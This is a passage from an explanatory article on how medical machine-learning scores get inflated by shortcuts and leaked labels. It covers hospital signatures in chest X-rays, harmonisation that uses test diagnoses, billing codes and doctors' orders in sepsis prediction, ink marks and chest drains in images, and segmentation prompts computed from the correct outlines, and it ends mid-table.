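| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training the network on images from both hospitals hardly changed how well it did within either one. Yet its AUROC on the pooled images was 0.931, far above the 0.733 and 0.805 it scored on each hospital's images separately. The pooled score can be higher because it also compares sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other, and the network could do well on those comparisons by recognising the hospital.

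A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

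### What the hospital alone scores

Suppose a method ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai image a 1 and every NIH image a 0. AUROC compares random pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and counts a tie as half. In the full dataset, 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai (91.5%), and 110,767 of the 138,648 images without it came from NIH (79.9%). Random pairs therefore divide up as follows:

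| Image with pneumonia | Image without | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731 | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.915 × 0.201 = 0.184 | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.068 | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017 | Wrong |

AUROC = 0.731 + (0.184 + 0.068) ÷ 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this blind baseline on their test images, where the proportions differed slightly. They added the baseline only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

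The same table almost reproduces the jointly trained network's score. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and only matches the joint network within each hospital. The same-hospital pairs, previously counted as ties, then contribute 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.198 instead of 0.126, and the AUROC becomes 0.929. So the pooled score of 0.931 is no evidence that the network detected pneumonia any better than its within-hospital scores of 0.733 and 0.805 suggest.

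The joint network scored 0.815 at Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network did there, so pooling the training data may have helped. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. A hospital that bought the network because of the 0.931 would still have got worse performance than it expected.

Recognising where an X-ray was taken does not always help a model much in predicting pneumonia. Within Mount Sinai, another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. By the same calculation,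 predicting pneumonia from the department alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.51, because the rates are fairly close and few of the images came from the emergency department.

### Changing only how common pneumonia was

Zech and colleagues tested whether the link between hospital and disease caused the inflated score by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with the same rate in men and women, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below shows the result of the calculation above for each set.

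| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | Hospital alone (AUROC) | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network scored about the same at Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates diverged in either direction, the score at the training hospitals rose by up to 0.16, while the Indiana score did not rise. This is strong evidence that the networks used the difference in rates. There is weaker evidence that this made them worse at detecting pneumonia elsewhere. Indiana scores fell in all four unbalanced sets, but the 95% intervals are wide, and even the lowest score's interval (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps that of the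 balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

### A shortcut or privileged information

These networks could identify the hospital from the pixels without being given its name, and they will still be able to when the same hospitals use them. At a new hospital, those pixels are not linked to a high or low rate of pneumonia. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It is part of the ordinary input and predicts the answer in the test data, but through a link that does not hold in the setting where the model is claimed to work.

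As with privileged information, whether the network can legitimately use the hospital signature depends on the claim being made. A doctor at Mount Sinai wants to know which patients there have pneumonia. Every image from that hospital has the same signature, so the signature can't help, and the relevant score is 0.805. A central office that read X-rays for both hospitals could legitimately take each one's pneumonia rate into account, and 0.931 would fairly describe how well the network ranked the combined queue. If the developer claims that the network detects pneumonia at any hospital, the signature is a shortcut.

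Information about the hospital would be privileged if the testers supplied it but the real system could not get it, such as a column giving each hospital's pneumonia rate when the product is meant for places where nobody has measured it. Some features of the image also qualify, because they exist only once someone has made the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which often appear in NIH images labelled with that condition. A network that learns to find the tube will be useless for a patient who hasn't been treated yet. Since doctors everywhere use chest tubes, testing at another hospital might not expose the problem.

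To repair a test that includes a privileged column, testers can withhold the column and measure the score again. Removing a hospital's signature would require altering the images, so testers have to change the test set instead, by using images from a new hospital or by making the disease equally common at every source.

### COVID-19 models trained on two separate collections

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. An X-ray's collection then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so the calculation above gives a blind baseline of 1.0.

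DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific publications and other web sources, and its negative images came from the NIH. When they tested their models on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

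They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they show that the models used the markers but not how much the markers contributed to the overall score.

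In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) set a harder task, telling COVID-19 from other pneumonia, and cropped the images to the lungs to remove markers and text. With COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH, their model had an AUROC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. A score below 0.5 suggests that the features the model had learned tended to indicate the wrong diagnosis at the new sources. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.96 and 0.63.

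Further training on 80 images per class from new sources improved the model's accuracy on those sources. But the COVID-19 images again came from one collection and the pneumonia images from another, so the model may just have learned to recognise the two new collections. Ben Ahmed and colleagues do not claim that it had learned to recognise the disease.

Testing at an outside hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, relying on it raises the score at the outside hospital too. Better data collection helps with at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts. They detected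 telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular early dataset, but none in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Microscope slides of tumours have similar signatures, because laboratories differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied six cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection that many researchers use both to train and to test models. Their networks identified the hospital that supplied each slide with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given the patients' clinical details instead of slides averaged only 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the networks' success. Standard methods of evening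 out the slides' colours left the networks' AUROC above 0.85.

They then tested predictions of 58 patient and tumour features in two ways. In the usual test, slides from one hospital can appear in both the training and the test data. In the stricter test, each hospital's slides appear in only one of the two, and an optimisation procedure chooses the split so that each part has a similar share of positive cases. AUROC was 0.069 lower on average in the stricter test. Of the 56 features that had seemed predictable in the usual test, 20 were no longer predictable in the stricter one.

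In breast cancer, as one would expect, the AUROC for predicting a patient's ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, while scores for most features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, barely changed. Many predictions of genetic mutations also held up, so the stricter test doesn't lower every score. The test was less reliable for colorectal cancer, where few hospitals contributed and the split was often uneven.

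Some models perform just as well at a new hospital. *External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model that came second in a 2020 competition to detect blood clots in the lungs. On CT scans of 1,038 patients in Dresden, its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.89 in its developer's own test. It missed none of the 136 large central clots, but it missed 45 of the 72 patients who had clots only in the smallest branches, which it had not been trained to find. The Dresden test may have been somewhat easier, because the researchers left out scans with ambiguous radiology reports. Even so, a strong result at a new hospital is much better evidence than a high pooled score. Such results are not typical, and Hahlbohm and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by at least 0.1 of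 AUROC.

### Removing the hospital's signature with the patient's diagnosis

Researchers who pool brain scans or laboratory results often try to remove the differences between hospitals before training a model. They call this harmonisation, and the most widely used method is ComBat. Some versions need the patient's diagnosis to adjust the test data. Of the clinical cases, this is the closest to giving a model the ground truth when it makes its prediction.

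For each measurement, such as the thickness of one part of the brain, ComBat estimates how far a hospital's values are shifted (γ) and how widely they spread compared with the pooled data (δ). It then computes

adjusted value = (y − m − γ) ÷ δ + m

where y is the patient's measurement and m is the value that ComBat would expect from facts the researcher has asked it to preserve, such as age.

This works badly when hospital and disease are correlated. If one hospital scanned mostly patients with dementia and another mostly healthy people, ComBat treats the difference between their scans as a scanner effect and removes it, along with the signs of dementia. *Site effects how-to and when*, an overview of these methods, points out that variation shared by hospital and outcome cannot be assigned to either with certainty. Researchers therefore often include the diagnosis among the facts to preserve.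 But m then depends on the diagnosis, so the software needs a test patient's diagnosis to adjust that patient's scan.

Rearranging the formula shows where the diagnosis enters:

adjusted value = (y − γ) ÷ δ + (1 − 1 ÷ δ) × m

The size of the leak depends on how much the hospitals differ in spread. If δ is 1.25, the measurement moves a fifth of the way towards m, the value expected for the patient's true diagnosis. If δ is 1, m cancels out and the diagnosis has no direct effect on the test scan.

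Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the effect on four tasks: predicting age, sex and dementia (including milder impairment) from brain scans, and predicting death in hospital from the blood tests of patients with sepsis. They selected patients so that the source of the data would be closely linked to the outcome. The last row below is a blind baseline that uses only the source, calculated from their descriptions of the samples.

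| Treatment of the data | Age, average error (years) | Sex (AUROC) | Dementia (AUROC) | Death from sepsis (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 6.2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| ComBat fitted to all data, with outcomes | 3.8 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ComBat fitted to training data, test outcomes supplied | 4.3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ComBat without outcomes | 15.9 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
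| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Source alone | about 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | about 0.97 |

Supplying ComBat with the test outcomes raised the dementia score from 0.64 to 0.84. But the fairer comparison for a developer is with no harmonisation, which scored 0.81. Against that baseline, the benefit was 0.03 for dementia, 0.02 for sepsis and nothing for sex, though the error in predicting age fell by almost two years.

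Nieto and colleagues' method, PrettYharmonize, amounts to a recovery procedure. It adjusts each test patient's data once for every outcome the patient might have and makes a prediction from each version. A second model, trained on how such predictions differ when the assumed outcome is right or wrong, combines them into a final answer. PrettYharmonize never uses the patient's true outcome, but it performed about as well as the versions of ComBat that use it, so the privileged-information gap with this procedure is roughly zero.

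The last row shows that on age, dementia and sepsis, someone who knew only which collection or hospital the data came from would have beaten every method in the table. A good score could therefore come from the source instead of the patient's biology. In simulated data containing only hospital effects, PrettYharmonize reduced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, removing most but not all of the false signal. When Nieto and colleagues balanced the outcomes across sources, the dementia score was about 0.71 with every method, including no harmonisation. They acknowledge that real datasets usually lie between these extremes.

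Published studies do adjust test data by outcome. In *Neural signatures of emotion regulation* (Rieck, Wrobel and colleagues, 2024), a model used brain scans to tell whether people were looking at neutral pictures, looking at unpleasant ones, or trying to feel less upset by unpleasant ones. It was 82.5% accurate on 40 people scanned at a different site. But before that test, Rieck and colleagues harmonised the new scans with CovBat, a relative of ComBat, separately for each of the three classes, which requires knowing the class of every scan. This can create accuracy by itself, because matching each class to its counterpart at the training site moves the scans towards the region the model assigns to that class, even if they contain no sign of the task. They gave no score without the adjustment, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The model was about as accurate in cross-validation at the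 original site, which suggests that the signal there is real, but the 82.5% is weak evidence that it transfers.

Adjusting data can reveal the answer even when the raw data contain no signal. A well-known study had reported that microbial DNA in tumours could identify the type of cancer, often with accuracy above 95%. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found that the study's method of removing batch effects had given many cancers distinctive values. For one virus, all 79 samples of an adrenal cancer had a raw count of zero, yet 71 of them had the same value after adjustment, 3.078874655. Apart from those 71, only 77 of the study's 17,625 samples had a value that low. According to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, the journal retracted the study in 2024. The original team has defended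 its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing support from an independent group of patients. The original accuracy figures can't be trusted even if the team is right about the biology.

Researchers increasingly fit the harmonisation to the training data alone. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, which used brain scans from 36 sites, confirmed that harmonising before splitting the data overstates performance. In its simulations, the effect was worse when each site had few patients. *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning*, from April 2026, fits the harmonisation to the training data alone. This is necessary, but it does not prevent all leakage. One of the leaking versions in Nieto and colleagues' experiment did the same and still needed the test patients'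 outcomes to adjust those patients' data.

Keeping whole hospitals out of the training data is a simpler check. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* reports that models distinguished people with depression from healthy people with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of up to 0.639 when every site contributed to both training and testing. When the models were tested on sites left out of training, balanced accuracy was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, whether or not the researchers used ComBat.

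## Hospital predictions built on codes and treatments recorded later

Some versions of ComBat need a test patient's diagnosis to adjust that patient's scan. Researchers who predict hospital patients' outcomes often supply the diagnosis more directly, as a column of data.

During a hospital stay, staff add vital signs, lab results, notes and treatment orders to the patient's record. Diagnosis codes usually come last. Hospitals take these codes from a standard list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and use them to bill for care. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025), a tutorial for researchers, coders typically assign them after the patient has left, and the codes don't show when the diagnosis was made.

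*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with abdominal pain and dies some days later. The table shows this example with invented dates.

| When | What happens | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The patient arrives in pain | Age, illnesses known from earlier visits, vital signs, "unspecified abdominal pain" |
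| Day 2 | A scan shows appendicitis | The scan report and a plan to operate |
| Day 4 | The patient goes into septic shock | Falling blood pressure, new test results, orders for antibiotics |
| Day 6 | The patient's heart stops and the patient dies | Notes on the resuscitation, and the death |
| After the stay | A coder reads the notes | Codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest |

A warning is most useful in the first day or two, while doctors can still act on it. But a research database often has a single list of diagnosis codes for the whole stay. In MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, the table of diagnoses has columns for the patient, the stay and the code, but none for the time. If a patient's heart stops later in the stay and a researcher joins that table to the day-1 record, the model's day-1 input will include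 the code for cardiac arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan would call that code an illegitimate feature.

### What the codes alone predict

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well these codes alone predict death in hospital. They trained three common types of model on diagnosis codes from MIMIC-IV, without vital signs, test results or medication. The data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. On later admissions of patients who were not in the training data, the models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976.

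This is a blind baseline, and it beat published models trained on the same database with much more of the record. The reason is visible in one of the three models, a logistic regression, where a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. A prediction of death based on brain death doesn't help a doctor. The other two models relied heavily on palliative care and on orders not to resuscitate.

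A less obvious clue was a superficial injury to the cornea, the 17th most important code in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code would indicate a low risk of death. Deleting only the obviously fatal diagnoses might therefore leave part of the leak.

They also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with the most cited from each year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs. MIMIC's documentation page *The d_icd_diagnoses table* states that hospitals assign these codes at the end of the stay, and its page *diagnoses_icd* adds that trained people determine them by reading signed clinical notes.

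The review doesn't show how much each of the 37 scores was inflated. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun those models without the codes, and a model that also has blood tests and vital signs may rely on codes much less than theirs did. Some studies may have used codes only for long-standing illnesses, and others may not have been meant for clinical use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), for example, predicts death in MIMIC-IV from each admission's own codes, but it does so to study how hospital data change over the years. The review is good evidence that the practice is common in work on this database, but it doesn't establish the average effect. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private hospital data are at least as badly affected, but acknowledge that they have no findings to support this.

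Studies of other predictions suggest that the effect varies widely. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) removed four codes that might reflect a cancer already under investigation, such as swelling and difficulty swallowing, and retrained its models. The C-index, a measure similar to AUROC for predicting when something will happen, fell from 0.916 to 0.882 in the best model and by slightly more in two others. This modest drop may overstate the leak from those codes, because some patients have a swelling on record before anyone suspects cancer.

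One model predicted repeat operations for infection after spinal disc surgery with an AUROC of 0.996. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Letter to the editor* that a single variable recorded after the operation could produce almost all of that score, because it carries information about the outcome.

Columns other than diagnoses can also leak the outcome. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) examined models meant for use around the time a nurse inserts a catheter or the patient is admitted. It rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias for their choice of inputs, mainly because the inputs included information that was only available later. Seven final models used the total time the catheter stayed in. In one study, that was 21 days for patients who got an infection and 7 for those who didn't. A model that updated its prediction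 daily could fairly use the number of days the catheter had been in so far.

### Diagnoses that doctors know at admission

Ramadan and colleagues object that the final list of codes mixes conditions doctors knew about from the start with ones that emerged later, and that MIMIC has no timestamps to separate them. They accept that many of the codes belong to the first group. A patient with diabetes had it before arriving, and a broken leg is usually apparent within the hour. They consider it safe to assume that staff know about chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits.

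US hospitals mark which conditions were present on admission. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (2020) recommends using this flag to keep only diagnoses recognised at admission, and excluding codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. But Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. The flag therefore records what the patient had on arrival, which may differ from what anyone knew at the time. The patient in the table had appendicitis on arrival, so a coder could correctly flag it as present, even though the day-1 record listed only "unspecified abdominal pain".

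Better timestamps would solve most of this problem. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the hospital's software stored each entry, because other times in the record may refer to the event itself, which is often documented later. Some hospitals also keep a dated list of each patient's current problems, and a model could use the problems listed at the time of prediction.

Codes from earlier stays are another option, provided nobody has since edited them in a payment dispute. A researcher could train one model on those codes and another on the codes from the current stay, and the difference between their scores would be a privileged-information gap. Ramadan and colleagues did not report this comparison. It would have a weakness in their data, because about 43% of admissions (180,640 of 422,534) are a patient's first in the database and so have no earlier codes. Developers and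 hospitals would both have to decide what the model should do in those cases.

### Orders that reveal what a doctor suspects

Correct timestamps don't solve the problem for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns of sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour.

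The model's inputs included antibiotics. An order for antibiotics enters the record when a doctor places it, so the model isn't using information from the future. But that doctor probably already suspects an infection. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) warns that avoiding leakage takes more than a "no time machine" rule.

The order is an ordinary input if a hospital uses the software to count its sepsis cases. But if Epic's model is supposed to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis, the order won't exist yet when the alert is needed.

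Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Malcom reports Singh's explanation in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Singh did not say that Epic had miscalculated, and some of the difference may come from counting different patients as having sepsis.

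The model also performed poorly in practice, missing 67% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert for 18% of stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model at the same hospital on 77,582 stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated the test with earlier cutoffs. The strictest cutoff was the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis, whether for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

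| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16 | 79 |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8 | 38 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5 | 20 |

The 5% precision in the last row is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so alerts for randomly chosen patients would have been right about as often.

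Reliance on the orders explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Moving the cutoff earlier also leaves the model with less data and a harder task. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the earlier cutoff alone would have lowered the performance of Epic's model by the same 0.09, reliance on orders accounts for the other 0.06.

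The scoring method may also make the model look worse than it is. It uses each patient's highest score before they met the sepsis criteria. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, but patients without sepsis never did, so their highest score could come from any point in a stay that typically lasted 86 hours. They had much more time to get a high score, which could help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

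The AUROC also depends on which order marks the cutoff. It was 0.61 with the first order for fluids and 0.53 with the first blood culture. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so that order is probably the better sign that they would learn nothing new from an alert. In a separate study reported by EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before Epic's score reached the higher, more accurate alert thresholds.

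An alert that comes after a doctor first suspects sepsis can still be useful if it makes a busy team act faster. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings. This is direct evidence of a benefit at one hospital system, which an AUROC can't provide, but it doesn't show that the software detected sepsis before the doctors did.

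### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They repeated the check that the original version had failed, counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

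| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first such order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The AUROC fell by at most 0.03, so the new model depends little on information that a doctor has already acted. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system. The Michigan figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.62 and 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found there, because the patients and the definition of sepsis differ. But Wong and colleagues also ran the original model on their own patients. It scored 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and the new version scored higher in every health system.

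Checking the earlier cutoff matters because patients can meet the formal criteria well after treatment should start. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues used.

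Doctors' actions also affect the ground truth. Under Sepsis-3, as applied in the validation, an infection counts as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having it, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years. They also note that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model.

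The AUROCs also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

To measure precision, the researchers chose a threshold for each health system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in the test data. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Even with these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

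## Medical images and case histories prepared by an expert

An order for antibiotics shows what a doctor suspects, but it has its own entry in the record, so testers can find it and leave it out. A doctor's judgement is harder to remove when it is part of the image or text the model has to interpret. For example, doctors mark the skin beside suspicious moles, and write up cases after working out which symptoms matter.

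### Ink beside a suspicious mole

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network trained on more than 120,000 images of skin growths and approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. They also cropped the ink out of the pictures by hand. In the table, sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of benign moles that the network correctly classified as benign.

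| Pictures | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | False alarms (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7 | 84.1 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100 | 45.8 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the growth | 100 | 97.2 | 3 | 0.993 |

The same growths appear in every row, which is strong evidence that the ink caused the extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the network learned to associate ink with cancer because ink was more common in the melanoma pictures used for training.

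Ink lowered the score here because every growth had it, including the benign ones. In a collection where doctors had marked only suspicious growths, the same association could raise the score. If a test combined the inked pictures of the melanomas with the plain pictures of the benign moles, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity 84.1%. The network would catch only one more melanoma than the 22 of 23 it caught without ink. But a blind baseline that only detected ink would have a perfect AUROC on that test.

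The network can use ink marks on the skin when it makes its prediction, but the marks are there only because a doctor has already examined the patient. A phone app for people who haven't seen a doctor won't have these marks to rely on. In a clinic that marks every mole before photographing it, the network would raise many false alarms.

Cropped pictures produced even fewer false alarms than the plain ones, perhaps because other things around a mole also mislead the network. But someone had to find the edges of each growth to crop the picture, and a product that depends on cropping needs a user or another program to do the same.

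### Drains in collapsed lungs

Chest drains, the tubes that appear in many NIH images of collapsed lungs, are a similar cue. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of drains on a network that reproduced a well-known model for the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had one.

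The network's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for those already treated with a drain, and 0.77 for those without one. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. For a product meant to find new cases, 0.77 is the relevant score, and testers can get it without retraining the network by leaving out the treated patients.

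The exact size of the effect is uncertain. If all three scores used the same X-rays of people without a collapsed lung, the overall AUROC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed. Collapses that doctors leave undrained may also be smaller and harder to see.

*Slicing Through Bias*, a 2024 paper, provides more direct evidence that networks use the drains. It investigated why networks detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other in a collection called CheXpert, where the share of patients with drains also differed by sex. When the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, the difference in detection between men and women was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that drains caused much of the difference, though some of it may have remained.

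Evidence of treatment is sometimes a legitimate cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a network that classifies limb X-rays as normal or abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images containing metal hardware, such as surgical screws. Hardware counts as an abnormality in the labels, so detecting it is part of the task.

Researchers still use the NIH collection and have to allow for the drains in its images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that images taken after treatment affect how a model's recall on the collection should be interpreted. The paper therefore repeats its main experiment on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung. The outlines confirm that each collapse is visible, but the images may still show drains.

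### Boxes and points computed from the correct outline

Segmentation models mark which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a tumour that a radiotherapy team must target. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) and the medical models based on it usually need a prompt. The user clicks on the object or draws a box around it, and the model returns an outline.

Collecting thousands of clicks from people is slow, so most researchers have a script compute the prompts. Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, describe a typical procedure:

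1. The script reads the correct outline, which an expert has drawn or approved.
2. For a box prompt, it finds the smallest rectangle that contains the whole object.
3. For a point prompt, it picks the pixel inside the object that is furthest from the edge.
4. The model receives the image and the prompt, and the script compares the resulting outline with the correct one.

Some researchers make the prompts less perfect. *RadSAM* (2025) randomly shifts each side of the box by −5 to +20 pixels. It also generates correction points by comparing the model's outline with the correct one and picking a pixel the model got wrong. In a test, such a correction reveals where the mistake is, which is the same fault as in a retry loop that uses the answer key.

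Researchers usually report the Dice score, which is F1 calculated over pixels. A program can get a high Dice score from a tight box around the object alone. A round object fills π ÷ 4, or 79%, of the smallest square around it, so a program that ignored the image and marked every pixel in the square would have a precision of 0.79, a recall of 1 and a Dice score of 0.88. The program would score lower on irregular objects, which fill less of their boxes, but most papers would still need to report this blind baseline.

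### Prompts from people

Whether computed prompts inflate the score depends on what prompts people would give instead. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compared computed and human prompts on lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, in CT scans of 1,179 patients. The human prompts came from a senior radiologist, a medical student and three people with no medical background.

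| Prompts given to SAM | Dice score (%) |
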